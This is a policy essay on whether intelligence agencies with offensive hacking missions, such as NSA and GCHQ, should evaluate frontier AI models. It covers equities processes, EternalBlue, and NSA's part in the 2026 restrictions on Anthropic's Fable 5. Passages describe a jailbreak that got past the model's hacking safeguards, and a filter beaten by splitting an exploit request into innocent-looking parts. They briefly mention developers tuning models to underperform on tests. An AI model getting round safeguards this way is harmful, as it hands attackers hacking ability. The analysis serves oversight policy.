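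An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have an interest. If they disagree, their experts try to resolve it, and the board votes if they can't. An agency that still objects can take the dispute to the National Security Council. The agency that found the flaw should normally tell the maker within seven business days of a decision to disclose. If the flaw is kept, the board reconsiders the decision every year, or sooner if someone else starts exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only certain organisations or limiting how the government uses the flaw.

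The criteria fall into four groups. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw, how much harm the flaw could do, and whether users would install a fix. The operational criteria cover the flaw's value against important targets and whether agencies could get the same information another way. The last two groups concern relations with industry and with other countries. The charter doesn't assign weights to the criteria. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, argued in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that even a software maker struggles to judge the risk, because it can't count all the medical devices and bank machines that contain its code.

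As the secretariat, NSA receives the submissions, notifies the other agencies and keeps the records, but it doesn't decide the outcome alone. It is also probably the agency with the most flaws to submit, so its administrative role does little to reassure people who already distrust it.

The board doesn't review every flaw. Exceptions cover agreements with partners and certain sensitive operations, but the details are classified. According to Zero Day, the exceptions include flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and some that foreign governments share. Agencies must report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw because it had bought the use of a tool without the technical details.

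It's hard to tell how well the process works. Michael Daniel, who was Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 NSA reviewed its own flaws internally but the wider process barely functioned. Officials have since claimed that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has the only detailed public figures. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 new submissions and 10 it had withheld in earlier years. The office doesn't know how many the makers fixed.

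The number of flaws kept that year is secret. If the 90% claim held for new submissions, agencies reviewed about 32 and kept about 3. If they disclosed only half, they kept 29. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, the remaining 10% could include the most dangerous flaws. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the figures, complained to Zero Day that the public still doesn't know how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

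The reporting duty is law, but the rest is policy that a president can change. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process needs to change anyway because AI is about to uncover so many flaws. They also recall that NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the makers to know about them.

The process covers flaws that any government agency or its contractors discover. A zero-day that a model found during a test at NIST or CISA could therefore go to the same board as one that NSA found. Moving the test to a civilian agency would change who submits the flaw and argues for disclosure, but it wouldn't give that agency the final decision.

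### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing to take over computers across a network without the user clicking on anything. Former NSA employees told The Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and gained exceptional intelligence from it. Some had also discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. If their dates are right, NSA knew of the flaw by 2012. According to Daniel, the wider equities process was barely working at that time.

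In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. It later listed more of them for sale by name. According to *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Weaver, 2019), NSA then realised that the group had its EternalBlue tool and warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

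Many organisations had not installed the patch by 12 May, 59 days after Microsoft released it. That day a malicious program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupting around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same tool in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

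Intelligence agencies call a flaw NOBUS, for "nobody but us", when they think only they can exploit it. EternalBlue shows that this judgement can fail even if nobody else discovers the flaw, because the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool itself. In the formula above, r therefore has to include the chance of theft. Much of the harm fell on hospitals and companies outside the United States, which an American agency might easily give too little weight.

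The case is weaker evidence against joint agencies in particular. A purely offensive agency would have had the same reason to keep the flaw secret, and perhaps less reason to warn Microsoft once it lost control of the tool. Earlier disclosure would probably have protected many users by giving them years instead of weeks to install the patch. But some hospitals ran versions of Windows so old that Microsoft no longer routinely patched them, and some victims would no doubt have ignored a warning from any agency.

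The White House published its revised charter that November. The Washington Times (2017) linked the move to growing concern about lost government hacking tools. Rob Joyce, who ran the process, had previously led NSA's hacking unit. He argued that the government should keep some flaws because it needs them against highly capable adversaries it might not otherwise detect, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

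### GCHQ's process

Britain published its own equities process a year later. GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it doesn't disclose every flaw it finds. As in the United States, officials presume that disclosure is best. Tech Monitor reported that GCHQ will keep a flaw secret only for what it calls "a clear and overriding national security benefit". Officials reconsider each flaw kept secret within twelve months.

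The British process gives defenders more formal power than the American one, in which they have seats on a board that can outvote them. In Britain, a technical panel from the intelligence agencies examines each flaw first, and harder cases go to an Equity Board, which other departments can join. The board's chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive. The chief executive also chairs a committee that checks the process and can take disputed cases, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

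But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the person with the most influence over disclosure works for the head of a spy agency. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement from a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but complained that nearly all the decision-makers came from the intelligence community. The American board includes the Commerce and Treasury departments, which have more reason than intelligence agencies do to consider the economy.

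Britain has the better outside check. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies, inspects the process through an office known as IPCO. Its inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and watched a board meeting. They saw evidence of careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned whether GCHQ was tracking the total risk from all the flaws it had kept. Decisions that are reasonable individually can add up to a large risk. If GCHQ kept twenty flaws, each with an independent 3% chance of causing serious harm, the probability that at least one would do so is about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰).

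The inspectors also recommended better oversight by ministers. The inspectors' own role began as a voluntary arrangement at GCHQ's invitation and has had a legal basis since December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. The public still has no annual count of British disclosures. A former head of GCHQ has put the disclosure rate above 90%, which is similar to the American claim and lacks the same details.

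The best-known British disclosure is BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that the NCSC reported to Microsoft in 2019. It let an attacker take complete control of some older systems without a password, and Microsoft fixed even versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Weaver considered three explanations for the disclosure: GCHQ found the flaw and disclosed it straight away, used it until an adversary captured it, or caught an adversary using it. He thought that all three reflected well on GCHQ, but only the first would show that the agency gave up a powerful weapon it could have kept. GCHQ hadn't said which was true.

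### Joint and separate agencies

Countries with similar needs have organised cyber defence quite differently.

| Defensive body | Where it sits | Does the same agency break into foreign systems? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate (US) | NSA, in the Defense Department | Yes |
| NCSC (Britain) | GCHQ | Yes |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Yes |
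| CISA (US) | Department of Homeland Security | No |
| BSI (Germany) | Interior Ministry | No |
| ANSSI (France) | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat | No |

The joint bodies have produced some useful defensive work. Tech Monitor reported that, when GCHQ published its process, the NCSC was among the top five contributors to a Microsoft scheme that recognises people who report flaws. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, also runs an equities process, which favours disclosure, according to its *Communication Security Establishment Equities Management Framework Fact Sheet*.

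Britain has a precedent for a joint agency supervising public evaluations of a company's products. The Chinese company Huawei paid for a centre in England that examined its telecoms equipment for security flaws. The head of the NCSC, who was also on GCHQ's board, chaired the centre's oversight board, and a Huawei executive was his deputy (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). The oversight board's published reports were often harsh, and for several years it could give only limited assurance that Huawei's equipment was safe to use. This shows that people from a joint agency can run a credible evaluation and publish bad news. But GCHQ had little to lose by criticising a Chinese supplier, and the reports don't show whether its hackers used anything the centre found.

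Germany instead separated defence from spying in 1991, when it created BSI from an office with roots in the cipher department of its foreign intelligence service. BSI can warn the public about insecure products and has no spying mission. However, it answers to the interior minister, who is also responsible for the federal police and domestic intelligence. In 2015 the website netzpolitik.org reported, from internal correspondence, that BSI had helped with the federal police's surveillance software while denying it. The separation did not prevent a loss of trust, because the agencies shared a minister and some work.

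France keeps offence and defence further apart. ANSSI, the defensive agency, reports to the prime minister, while the foreign intelligence service and the military's cyber command belong to the armed forces ministry. French law lets researchers acting in good faith report flaws to ANSSI in confidence. The agencies still meet to coordinate their response to major attacks, so ANSSI can learn from the state's hackers without employing them. France publishes too little about how it handles flaws to show whether it discloses more of them than Britain does.

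CISA has a similar separation and a natural route for disclosure. It is the only sponsor of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard number, and it coordinates repairs with software makers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). But Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a commentary by a security company with products to sell, reported that CISA had lost a third of its workforce and faced a proposed budget cut of $500 million. An agency in that state would find it hard to take on much new testing.

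In practice, CISA isn't wholly separate from offence either. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it helps run the June order's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, alongside the Department of War, which includes NSA. Companies that report flaws there have to trust the military not to exploit them before the software's makers fix them.

### The argument against a dual-mandate evaluator

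The case against letting NSA or GCHQ evaluate frontier models has five premises:

1. A test will sometimes reveal something that the agency's hackers could use better if nobody else knew it.
2. The hackers will learn about it.
3. When spying and protection conflict, the agency will tend to favour spying.
4. Outsiders can't check whether it did.
5. A separate evaluator would avoid these problems without creating worse ones.

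Governments' use of equities processes shows they accept that keeping some flaws secret can be useful. Supporters of joint agencies can reply that offensive and defensive interests usually align, since the United States runs much of the same software as the NSA's targets and most flaws probably aren't worth keeping secret. That makes conflicts rarer, but they may still include the most dangerous flaws.

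An agency's rules determine whether its hackers hear about a test result. It could put its testers in a separate unit and forbid them to pass anything on. But supporters of joint agencies usually praise them for sharing findings faster. A hacker who recognises a technique can warn a defender in the same agency that afternoon, while a separate agency might wait weeks for a declassified report. A joint agency that keeps its testers apart gives up much of this advantage.

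The evidence that agencies with both mandates put spying ahead of defence is mixed. Dual_EC_DRBG, the long use of EternalBlue and the small size of NSA's defensive arm before the merger suggest that they do. The NCSC's control of the British disclosure process and the flaws that both agencies have reported to Microsoft suggest otherwise. Outsiders cannot check the claimed disclosure rates, which limits their value as evidence. It is reasonable to believe that defence usually takes priority and still worry about the few cases where overriding it would do the most harm.

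In Britain, IPCO's inspectors can check secret decisions and have criticised them in public. A similar inspector could review how an agency handled a model test. This might satisfy British ministers but not a foreign customer, who has no particular reason to trust a British inspector. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees receive classified reports on the equities process, but Wyden's office considers even those inadequate for oversight.

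The last premise seems to me the most doubtful.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, argued that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws, and the NCSC would see fewer of them and have less say in what happened next. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes him as expecting greater risk to the country as a result. He was defending his own employer's structure, but the point is a good one, because a separate evaluator controls only what it finds itself.

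People also argue that attackers make the best defenders because they know which weaknesses matter and how intruders think. BlueKeep fits that view, but private researchers with no spying mission have also found many serious flaws, and Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview found thousands. As models get better at finding flaws, an evaluator will depend less on its own hackers for that work, though it may still need them to judge which flaws a real adversary would use.

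Separate agencies can withhold information as well. In 2021 the FBI obtained a key that could unlock the computers of hundreds of businesses hit by a ransomware gang. It held the key back for almost three weeks, partly to avoid alerting the gang to a planned operation against it. The gang's servers went offline before the FBI could act. The FBI is not a signals intelligence agency, but it also had both a target to pursue and victims to protect. CISA has no targets of its own, so it would have less reason to withhold information. Agencies that do have targets could still press it to, especially if its evidence came from their classified intelligence and it needed their permission to share it.

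## How an offensive mandate can affect whether and when a model is released

NSA has reasons to want frontier models for itself. It was reportedly using Mythos Preview by April 2026 (Curry, 2026, *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation*). The Defense Department, which includes NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. In June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside NSA to help it use Mythos for intelligence. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted in its summary of the story that it was unconfirmed whether this included offensive operations.

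An agency that uses frontier models for hacking can benefit from a release decision in ways that a purely defensive agency can't. A later public release gives its hackers more time with a tool that their targets lack, and a quick review may get them the tool sooner. If only a few organisations get early access, fewer foreign companies can use the model to find and fix the flaws that the hackers rely on. But a defensive agency such as CISA might also want to delay release so that hospitals have time to install patches, or limit early access to reduce the risk of a leak. Outsiders usually can't tell from the decision alone whether the motive was offensive or defensive.

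### Designation as a covered model

The director of NSA decides whether a model counts as covered, and a trial on the government's own secret networks would be useful evidence for that decision. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies ran such a trial with Mythos, and the trial became public in June 2026. An anonymous US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

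Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a Senate hearing on 11 June. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and named General Joshua Rudd, who leads both NSA and Cyber Command, as his source. Finding a weakness is only one step towards breaking in, and "certain vulnerabilities" could mean a handful in one system. The quotation spread online as a story that Mythos had "hacked the NSA". According to Tom's Hardware, the writer who had first reported it then clarified that Mythos had worked alongside other tools in an authorised test, under very specific simulated conditions. That account still includes a breach, so it falls between the official's version and Warner's.

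NSA declined to comment, so its exact role in the trial is unknown. It probably took part, since Warner cited its director, Rudd, and its own testers had access to Mythos. If Warner quoted Rudd accurately, the most alarming public claim about a model's hacking ability came from the official who decides which models are covered.

The NIST centre could not have learned as much from a practice network. However, the trial doesn't measure uplift. Good human testers might also have found weaknesses in those systems within hours, and neither Warner nor the official compared the results with what such testers could do. The result may also partly reflect poor network maintenance. Either way, NSA had good reason to want the flaws repaired, because it has a duty to protect those systems.

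The agency's interests are less clear when it sets the threshold. It might prefer a low threshold, which would bring more models into the early-access scheme for it to study, or a high one, which would let more models go straight to release so that it could buy them sooner. Both effects are only possibilities, but the public could not detect either because the threshold is classified.

### The early-access period

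A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Government staff with experience in offensive cyber operations could use that time to test the model against realistic defences and read its transcripts critically. They could also keep using any technique they learned from it against foreign networks long after returning the model.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted much wider access to AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba said NSA was talking to several developers about carrying out the White House's voluntary testing scheme. He also said the pace of improvement in AI was pushing NSA to acquire and use it more aggressively. Access might mean using a model on the company's computers, running it on the government's,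 or testing it against classified networks. Kosiba didn't name the companies or confirm that any had given NSA an unreleased model.

NSA's wish for access is documented, but how much it has obtained is unknown. The word "all" covers far more than the June order, which concerns models with advanced hacking ability. Earlier that month, the White House had told developers that the testing scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone, including NSA, can download.

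NSA's dual role as tester and buyer creates a problem even without any misuse. A company that hopes to sell NSA a model may hesitate to refuse it early access, and NSA may be reluctant to slow down a supplier whose product its own staff are waiting for. A contract could separate testing from operational use by requiring testers to delete their copy after 30 days and requiring NSA to buy any copy it wants for operations. Staff would still remember what they learned during testing.

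OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-known model to have gone through a government review since the June order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios around the time of its release in September that the company had submitted the model and the process was "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the remark but named no agency as the reviewer. Altman also praised close work with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", which suggests that the NIST centre was involved. If OpenAI used the procedure in the order, NSA's director would also have had to decide whether Astra was covered. Neither his decision nor the length of the review is public, and it isn't known whether officials asked for changes.

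### The choice of trusted partners

An intelligence agency can contribute a great deal here. It may know that spies have already penetrated a company that seems reputable, which a civilian agency would probably miss. It may also know that a small supplier makes a part used by half the country's power stations, which a civilian agency might miss too.

The dispute over Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving approved organisations access to Mythos, shows how much the choice of recipients can matter. The programme began with 12 American companies, and Anthropic added about 40 more after consulting security agencies. In the spring of 2026 it gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 others also had access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) bases this account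 partly on The Washington Post, which reported that one newcomer was a South Korean telecoms company the administration suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. Other news outlets named the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

The episode damaged trust in Anthropic among national security officials. According to the Post, NSA was urging the administration to impose emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of its Mythos-class model for ordinary customers. This is the most direct public evidence that NSA tried to influence when people could use a model, but it comes from anonymous sources in one newspaper. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* noted the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos owns the newspaper. Bezos is the executive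 chairman of Amazon, which played an important part in what followed.

An agency with an offensive mission could also use the list to keep a flaw it exploits secret. Suppose that NSA reads a foreign ministry's messages through a flaw in a European company's routers. If the company received Mythos, its engineers might find and repair the flaw within days. NSA could object that the company had worrying foreign ties, and that might be true. No public evidence suggests that this happened in the Korean case, where officials were apparently worried about China gaining access. An agency with no foreign targets would have less reason to misapply the criteria, and making the criteria public would make it harder for any agency to do so.

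### Advice to the developer

The government can tell a developer what it found and recommend a stronger safeguard or a smaller launch. Advice from an agency that breaks into networks should be unusually specific. For example, it might say that a filter stops requests for a complete exploit but not five innocent-looking requests for its parts. But specific advice reveals what the agency knows how to do, so a signals intelligence agency has a reason to stay vague that CISA mostly lacks.

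Anthropic seems to have received little advice before it released Fable 5 on 9 June. It had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026). If both this account and the Post's are accurate, NSA was arguing within the government for controls while the company believed it was free to go ahead. NSA may have been worried mainly about who had Mythos rather than about Fable's safeguards. Even so, a warning before the launch would have been far more useful to the company than one after it.

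The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW's story on the end of the Anthropic controls. It isn't clear which agency wanted this or what part NSA had in it. After the events of June, a developer would find it hard to treat such a request as mere advice.

### Wider release and the June directive

On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, which they believed gave users some of the hacking ability the safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon had already told Anthropic. The White House asked NSA to help review the finding, and NSA confirmed that users could get past the safeguards. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that NSA's answer prompted the restrictions, and eWeek's *Anthropic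 vs Washington* gives much the same sequence.

Early the next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version. That evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring the company to get approval before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The rule applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, less than four days after Fable 5 became public.

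The directive was an "is informed" letter, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), a congressman who questioned the decision. The Commerce Department uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known use of American export controls on an AI model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress hadn't designed those powers for models that customers use over the internet. The June order, issued only ten days before the directive, had promised a voluntary process.

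Officials' main stated reason for the directive was the jailbreak, but Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected it to a suspicion that a group with links to China had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company, according to Fortune (2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the directive by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access, instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

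In an open letter, more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to withdraw the directive. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very capable but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many signers used other models for the same work every day. They argued that the government had taken the best tools from defenders without good reason. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft strategist, read Amazon's report and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions ordinary defenders ask.

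Much of the disagreement was about uplift, or how much an attacker would gain by removing the safeguards, given the other models available. The experts wanted to know this, but NSA reportedly answered that people could remove the safeguards. NSA could have studied uplift as well, but it had only about a day, which is long enough to reproduce a jailbreak and probably too short to compare several models properly. Officials had some reason to take a bypass seriously, because Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for the general public. But nobody in government has published evidence that this bypass gave attackers much they didn't already have, and on the public record the experts have the better argument.

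The Commerce Department issued the directive, and Lutnick led the talks that followed. Researchers from the NIST centre and staff from the Office of the National Cyber Director met Anthropic's experts at the department the following week. The NSA's documented role was therefore limited to checking one technical claim, and the evidence that it lobbied earlier comes from the Post's report. No public account shows that the NSA wanted the models withdrawn so that it could keep Mythos to itself.

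The outcome would have been an odd way of doing that, because NSA lost access too. Defense One (2026) relayed an official's account that NSA's red teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing and no longer could. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) also listed NSA among those affected. Perhaps officials hadn't expected Anthropic to turn the models off worldwide.

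About 100 selected organisations did get an advantage as the controls ended, because the government let them use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the remaining restrictions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure of the model's "alignment" with American interests, but it isn't clear from that statement what had changed technically.

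One official described a more lasting policy to Axios, under which any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration until the government's national security systems were secure enough to withstand it. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the arrangement amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". NSA would be well placed to judge when those systems were ready, since it protects them. But old government networks take years to replace, and a town's water company might be ready much earlier or later than a military network. An agency that benefited from delay could keep reporting, truthfully, that the work wasn't finished.

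### Discoveries by unreleased models

A developer can learn something dangerous from a model long before releasing it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published theoretical results that unreleased Claude models had found about lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that experts believe even quantum computers can't solve. The main result was a method that a quantum computer could use against some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that NIST designed to resist such computers. The method beats older ones only when the keys are far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical attack, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

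Two days later, the National Cyber Director's office, NSA and CISA published a joint statement on AI and cryptography. They confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They assessed these discoveries with the companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They didn't name the affected systems or give technical details, as The Paypers (2026) noted.

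NSA issued its own, more urgent advisory the same day. It called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It told operators of national security systems to list the encryption they rely on, move to quantum-resistant methods sooner, and isolate any equipment they couldn't fix yet. The two descriptions are compatible if one concerns present attacks and the other the next several years. A new rule already required quantum-resistant methods in national security purchases from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), so NSA had other reasons to publish advice that month.

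NSA's role is clearer here than in the other cases of 2026, because it signed the joint assessment and wrote the advisory. It also urged people to strengthen their encryption, which went against one of its own interests. A signals intelligence agency would like other countries' encryption to be weak, and agencies in several countries store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Supporters of the dual mandate can fairly count NSA's advice in the mandate's favour, especially after Dual_EC_DRBG.

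It wasn't a very hard choice, though, because Anthropic had already published its method, the method was useless against real messages, and American military networks depend on the same standards. The choice would be much harder if an unreleased model found a practical way to break a common cipher and only the developer and NSA knew. The public record doesn't show when the companies first told the government about their discoveries, or whether officials asked anyone to keep something back. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) quoted NSA referring to discoveries by "leading AI companies", so Anthropic's papers may be only part of what the agencies reviewed.

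### How long a flaw stays secret

An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it. Suppose that others have a chance p of finding it in any month, and that p stays the same. Then:

chance that the flaw stays secret for t months = (1 − p)ᵗ

The chance that somebody finds it within six months is about 3% at p = 0.5% (1 − 0.995⁶) and about 62% at p = 15% (1 − 0.85⁶).

The lower figure is close to a 2017 estimate by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research institute RAND. They studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders publicly disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in web browsers, the Android phone system and a common encryption library, and put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15% to 20%. RAND's flaws came from a private collection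 of working exploits, whereas Herr's team used bug reports for software that many people were examining.

| Assumption | Monthly chance p | Found within 6 months | Found within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2017 | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017, low estimate | 1.3% | 8% | 15% |
| Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017, high estimate | 1.8% | 11% | 20% |
| Invented figure for a world with capable models everywhere | 15% | 62% | 86% |

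Both 2017 estimates are out of date, because they describe a time when people did nearly all the searching. Today p is likely to be higher, since thousands of customers can point the same model at the same program and will tend to find the same flaws. On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about how quickly such abilities were developing. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) calls for swift action, and the head of NSA's defensive arm was among the signatories. CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected the public to have advanced hacking models within the year.

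But p might not rise as far as 15%. If popular software contains many thousands of flaws, different searchers may keep finding different ones, even with the same model. Testers could measure this by running a model on the same code twice. If the first run found 40 flaws, the second found 50, and 20 appeared in both, half of the first run's flaws would have turned up again, which would be a strong warning against keeping any of them secret. An agency could run this test before deciding whether to report a flaw, and it wouldn't need offensive expertise.

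In the earlier example of the foreign ministry's router, where the intelligence was worth 10, keeping the flaw made sense only while the chance of an attack at home was below 5%. Suppose for simplicity that the agency wants the flaw for six months and that every rediscovery leads to an attack. At p = 0.5%, the chance of an attack is 3%, so the agency should keep the flaw. Keeping it stops making sense once p passes about 0.85%, which is below even the lower estimate from Herr's team. At p = 15%, the intelligence would have to be worth about 125 to justify keeping the flaw.

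Many of the people who rediscover a flaw will be defenders, who report it and get it repaired. This reduces the expected harm, but it also ends the agency's spying through that flaw. If every rediscovery led to a prompt repair, the agency could expect about 5.9 months of access out of six at p = 0.5%, but only about 3.5 at p = 15%. More capable models therefore weaken the case for keeping an ordinary flaw secret, whether an attacker or a defender finds it next. They may also make an agency more anxious to use the flaws it has while those flaws still work.

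The formula also shows why an agency that keeps software flaws secret might want a model delayed. Suppose the agency learns of a flaw while testing an unreleased model, and that p, the monthly chance that somebody else finds it, is 0.5% before the public release and 15% afterwards. If the model is released after one month, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within six months is 1 − 0.995 × 0.85⁵, or about 56%. If it is released after four months, the chance is about 29%. The extra three months would protect the agency's access to its target. They would also give the software's maker more time to repair the flaw, but only if the agency had reported it. A record of when the agency reported each flaw to the software's maker would therefore be better evidence of its motive than the delay.

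### Could a whole model go through an equities process?

In the vulnerabilities equities process, agencies with different interests already argue about whether to disclose a flaw. A similar board could consider whether the public should have access to a powerful model. It might include the Commerce and Treasury departments, start from a presumption in favour of release and require written reasons for any delay. NSA would have to persuade the other members that a model was dangerous, and might find it harder to delay a release to protect an operation and call the delay a safety measure. That would be better than the process in June 2026, when the government apparently imposed worldwide restrictions little more than a day after a telephone call.

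Models differ from software flaws, however, in ways that limit this comparison. When the board discloses a flaw, the software's maker can write a repair, and the flaw becomes less dangerous as people install it. Nobody can repair a model in that sense without making it less useful, because the skill that finds a weakness for an attacker also finds it for the owner. Withholding a model may also leave defenders unaware of hundreds of flaws rather than one, although a trusted-partner scheme reduces this risk for the organisations on the list. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the United States needs to get these tools into widespread, safe use, since they won't strengthen its defences automatically.

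The government also has more control over its own knowledge of a flaw than over a company's product. The equities board can decide not to disclose a flaw, but to hold back a model, the government would need the developer's consent or a legal power like the one Lutnick used, which courts might not accept. Even with a sound legal basis, it couldn't stop a developer in another country from releasing a model.

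Time limits would also have to be much shorter. The American board reconsiders each secret flaw every year, but open-weight models recently matched the hacking ability of closed ones within four to seven months. If a rival matched a withheld model after five months, an eight-month delay would protect defenders for at most five months. For the last three, attackers could use the rival's model while American companies still waited for the original. A board might sensibly allow a few weeks for urgent repairs, with the delay ending automatically unless its members voted to extend it. Open-weight models would need a decision before release, because they cannot be recalled.

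Some test findings would fit the existing process much better than the model itself would. The board can already consider a software flaw that a model finds, and the agencies can report it to the software's maker while the model remains under review. A jailbreak is similar, because the developer can often block a particular one even if others remain. But an agency that knew how to strip the safeguards from a popular foreign chatbot might prefer to keep the method secret and use it for spying, as it might with a flaw in a foreign router. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government were reportedly working on a shared way to judge when a jailbreak is serious. If NSA takes part in those judgements, somebody should check whether it tells the developer about every jailbreak it finds.

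## What the public can be told about classified assessments

Checking whether NSA tells developers about every jailbreak it finds would require a record of what the agency had tested and learned. Part of that record could be public even if the tests were secret. An assessment produces six kinds of information, and an agency can publish or withhold each one separately.

| Information | Harm of publishing it | Harm of withholding it |
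|---|---|---|
| That the agency tested the model | May reveal an unannounced product, or tell foreign spies where to find a copy | Nobody outside can ask about the result or notice that the agency skipped a model |
| The method, such as the number of attempts and the computing budget | Little harm in outline, but fine detail may help a developer make a model underperform | Outsiders can't tell a thorough test from a token one, and other testers repeat the same mistakes |
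| The tasks | Spoils the test once models train on the answers, and may describe real networks, unrepaired flaws or dangerous biology | Nobody outside can spot a broken or irrelevant task |
| The threshold | Developers may aim just below it, and adversaries learn what the government tolerates | Developers can't plan for it or contest it, and nobody can check that the agency treats companies alike |
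| The score | Tells attackers which model to use and, if the target was real, how weak it is | The public has to rely on leaks and developers' claims, and nobody can compare the forecast with later attacks |
| What the agency or developer did about it | May point to a gap in the safeguards before the developer closes it | Nobody can tell whether the test made any difference |

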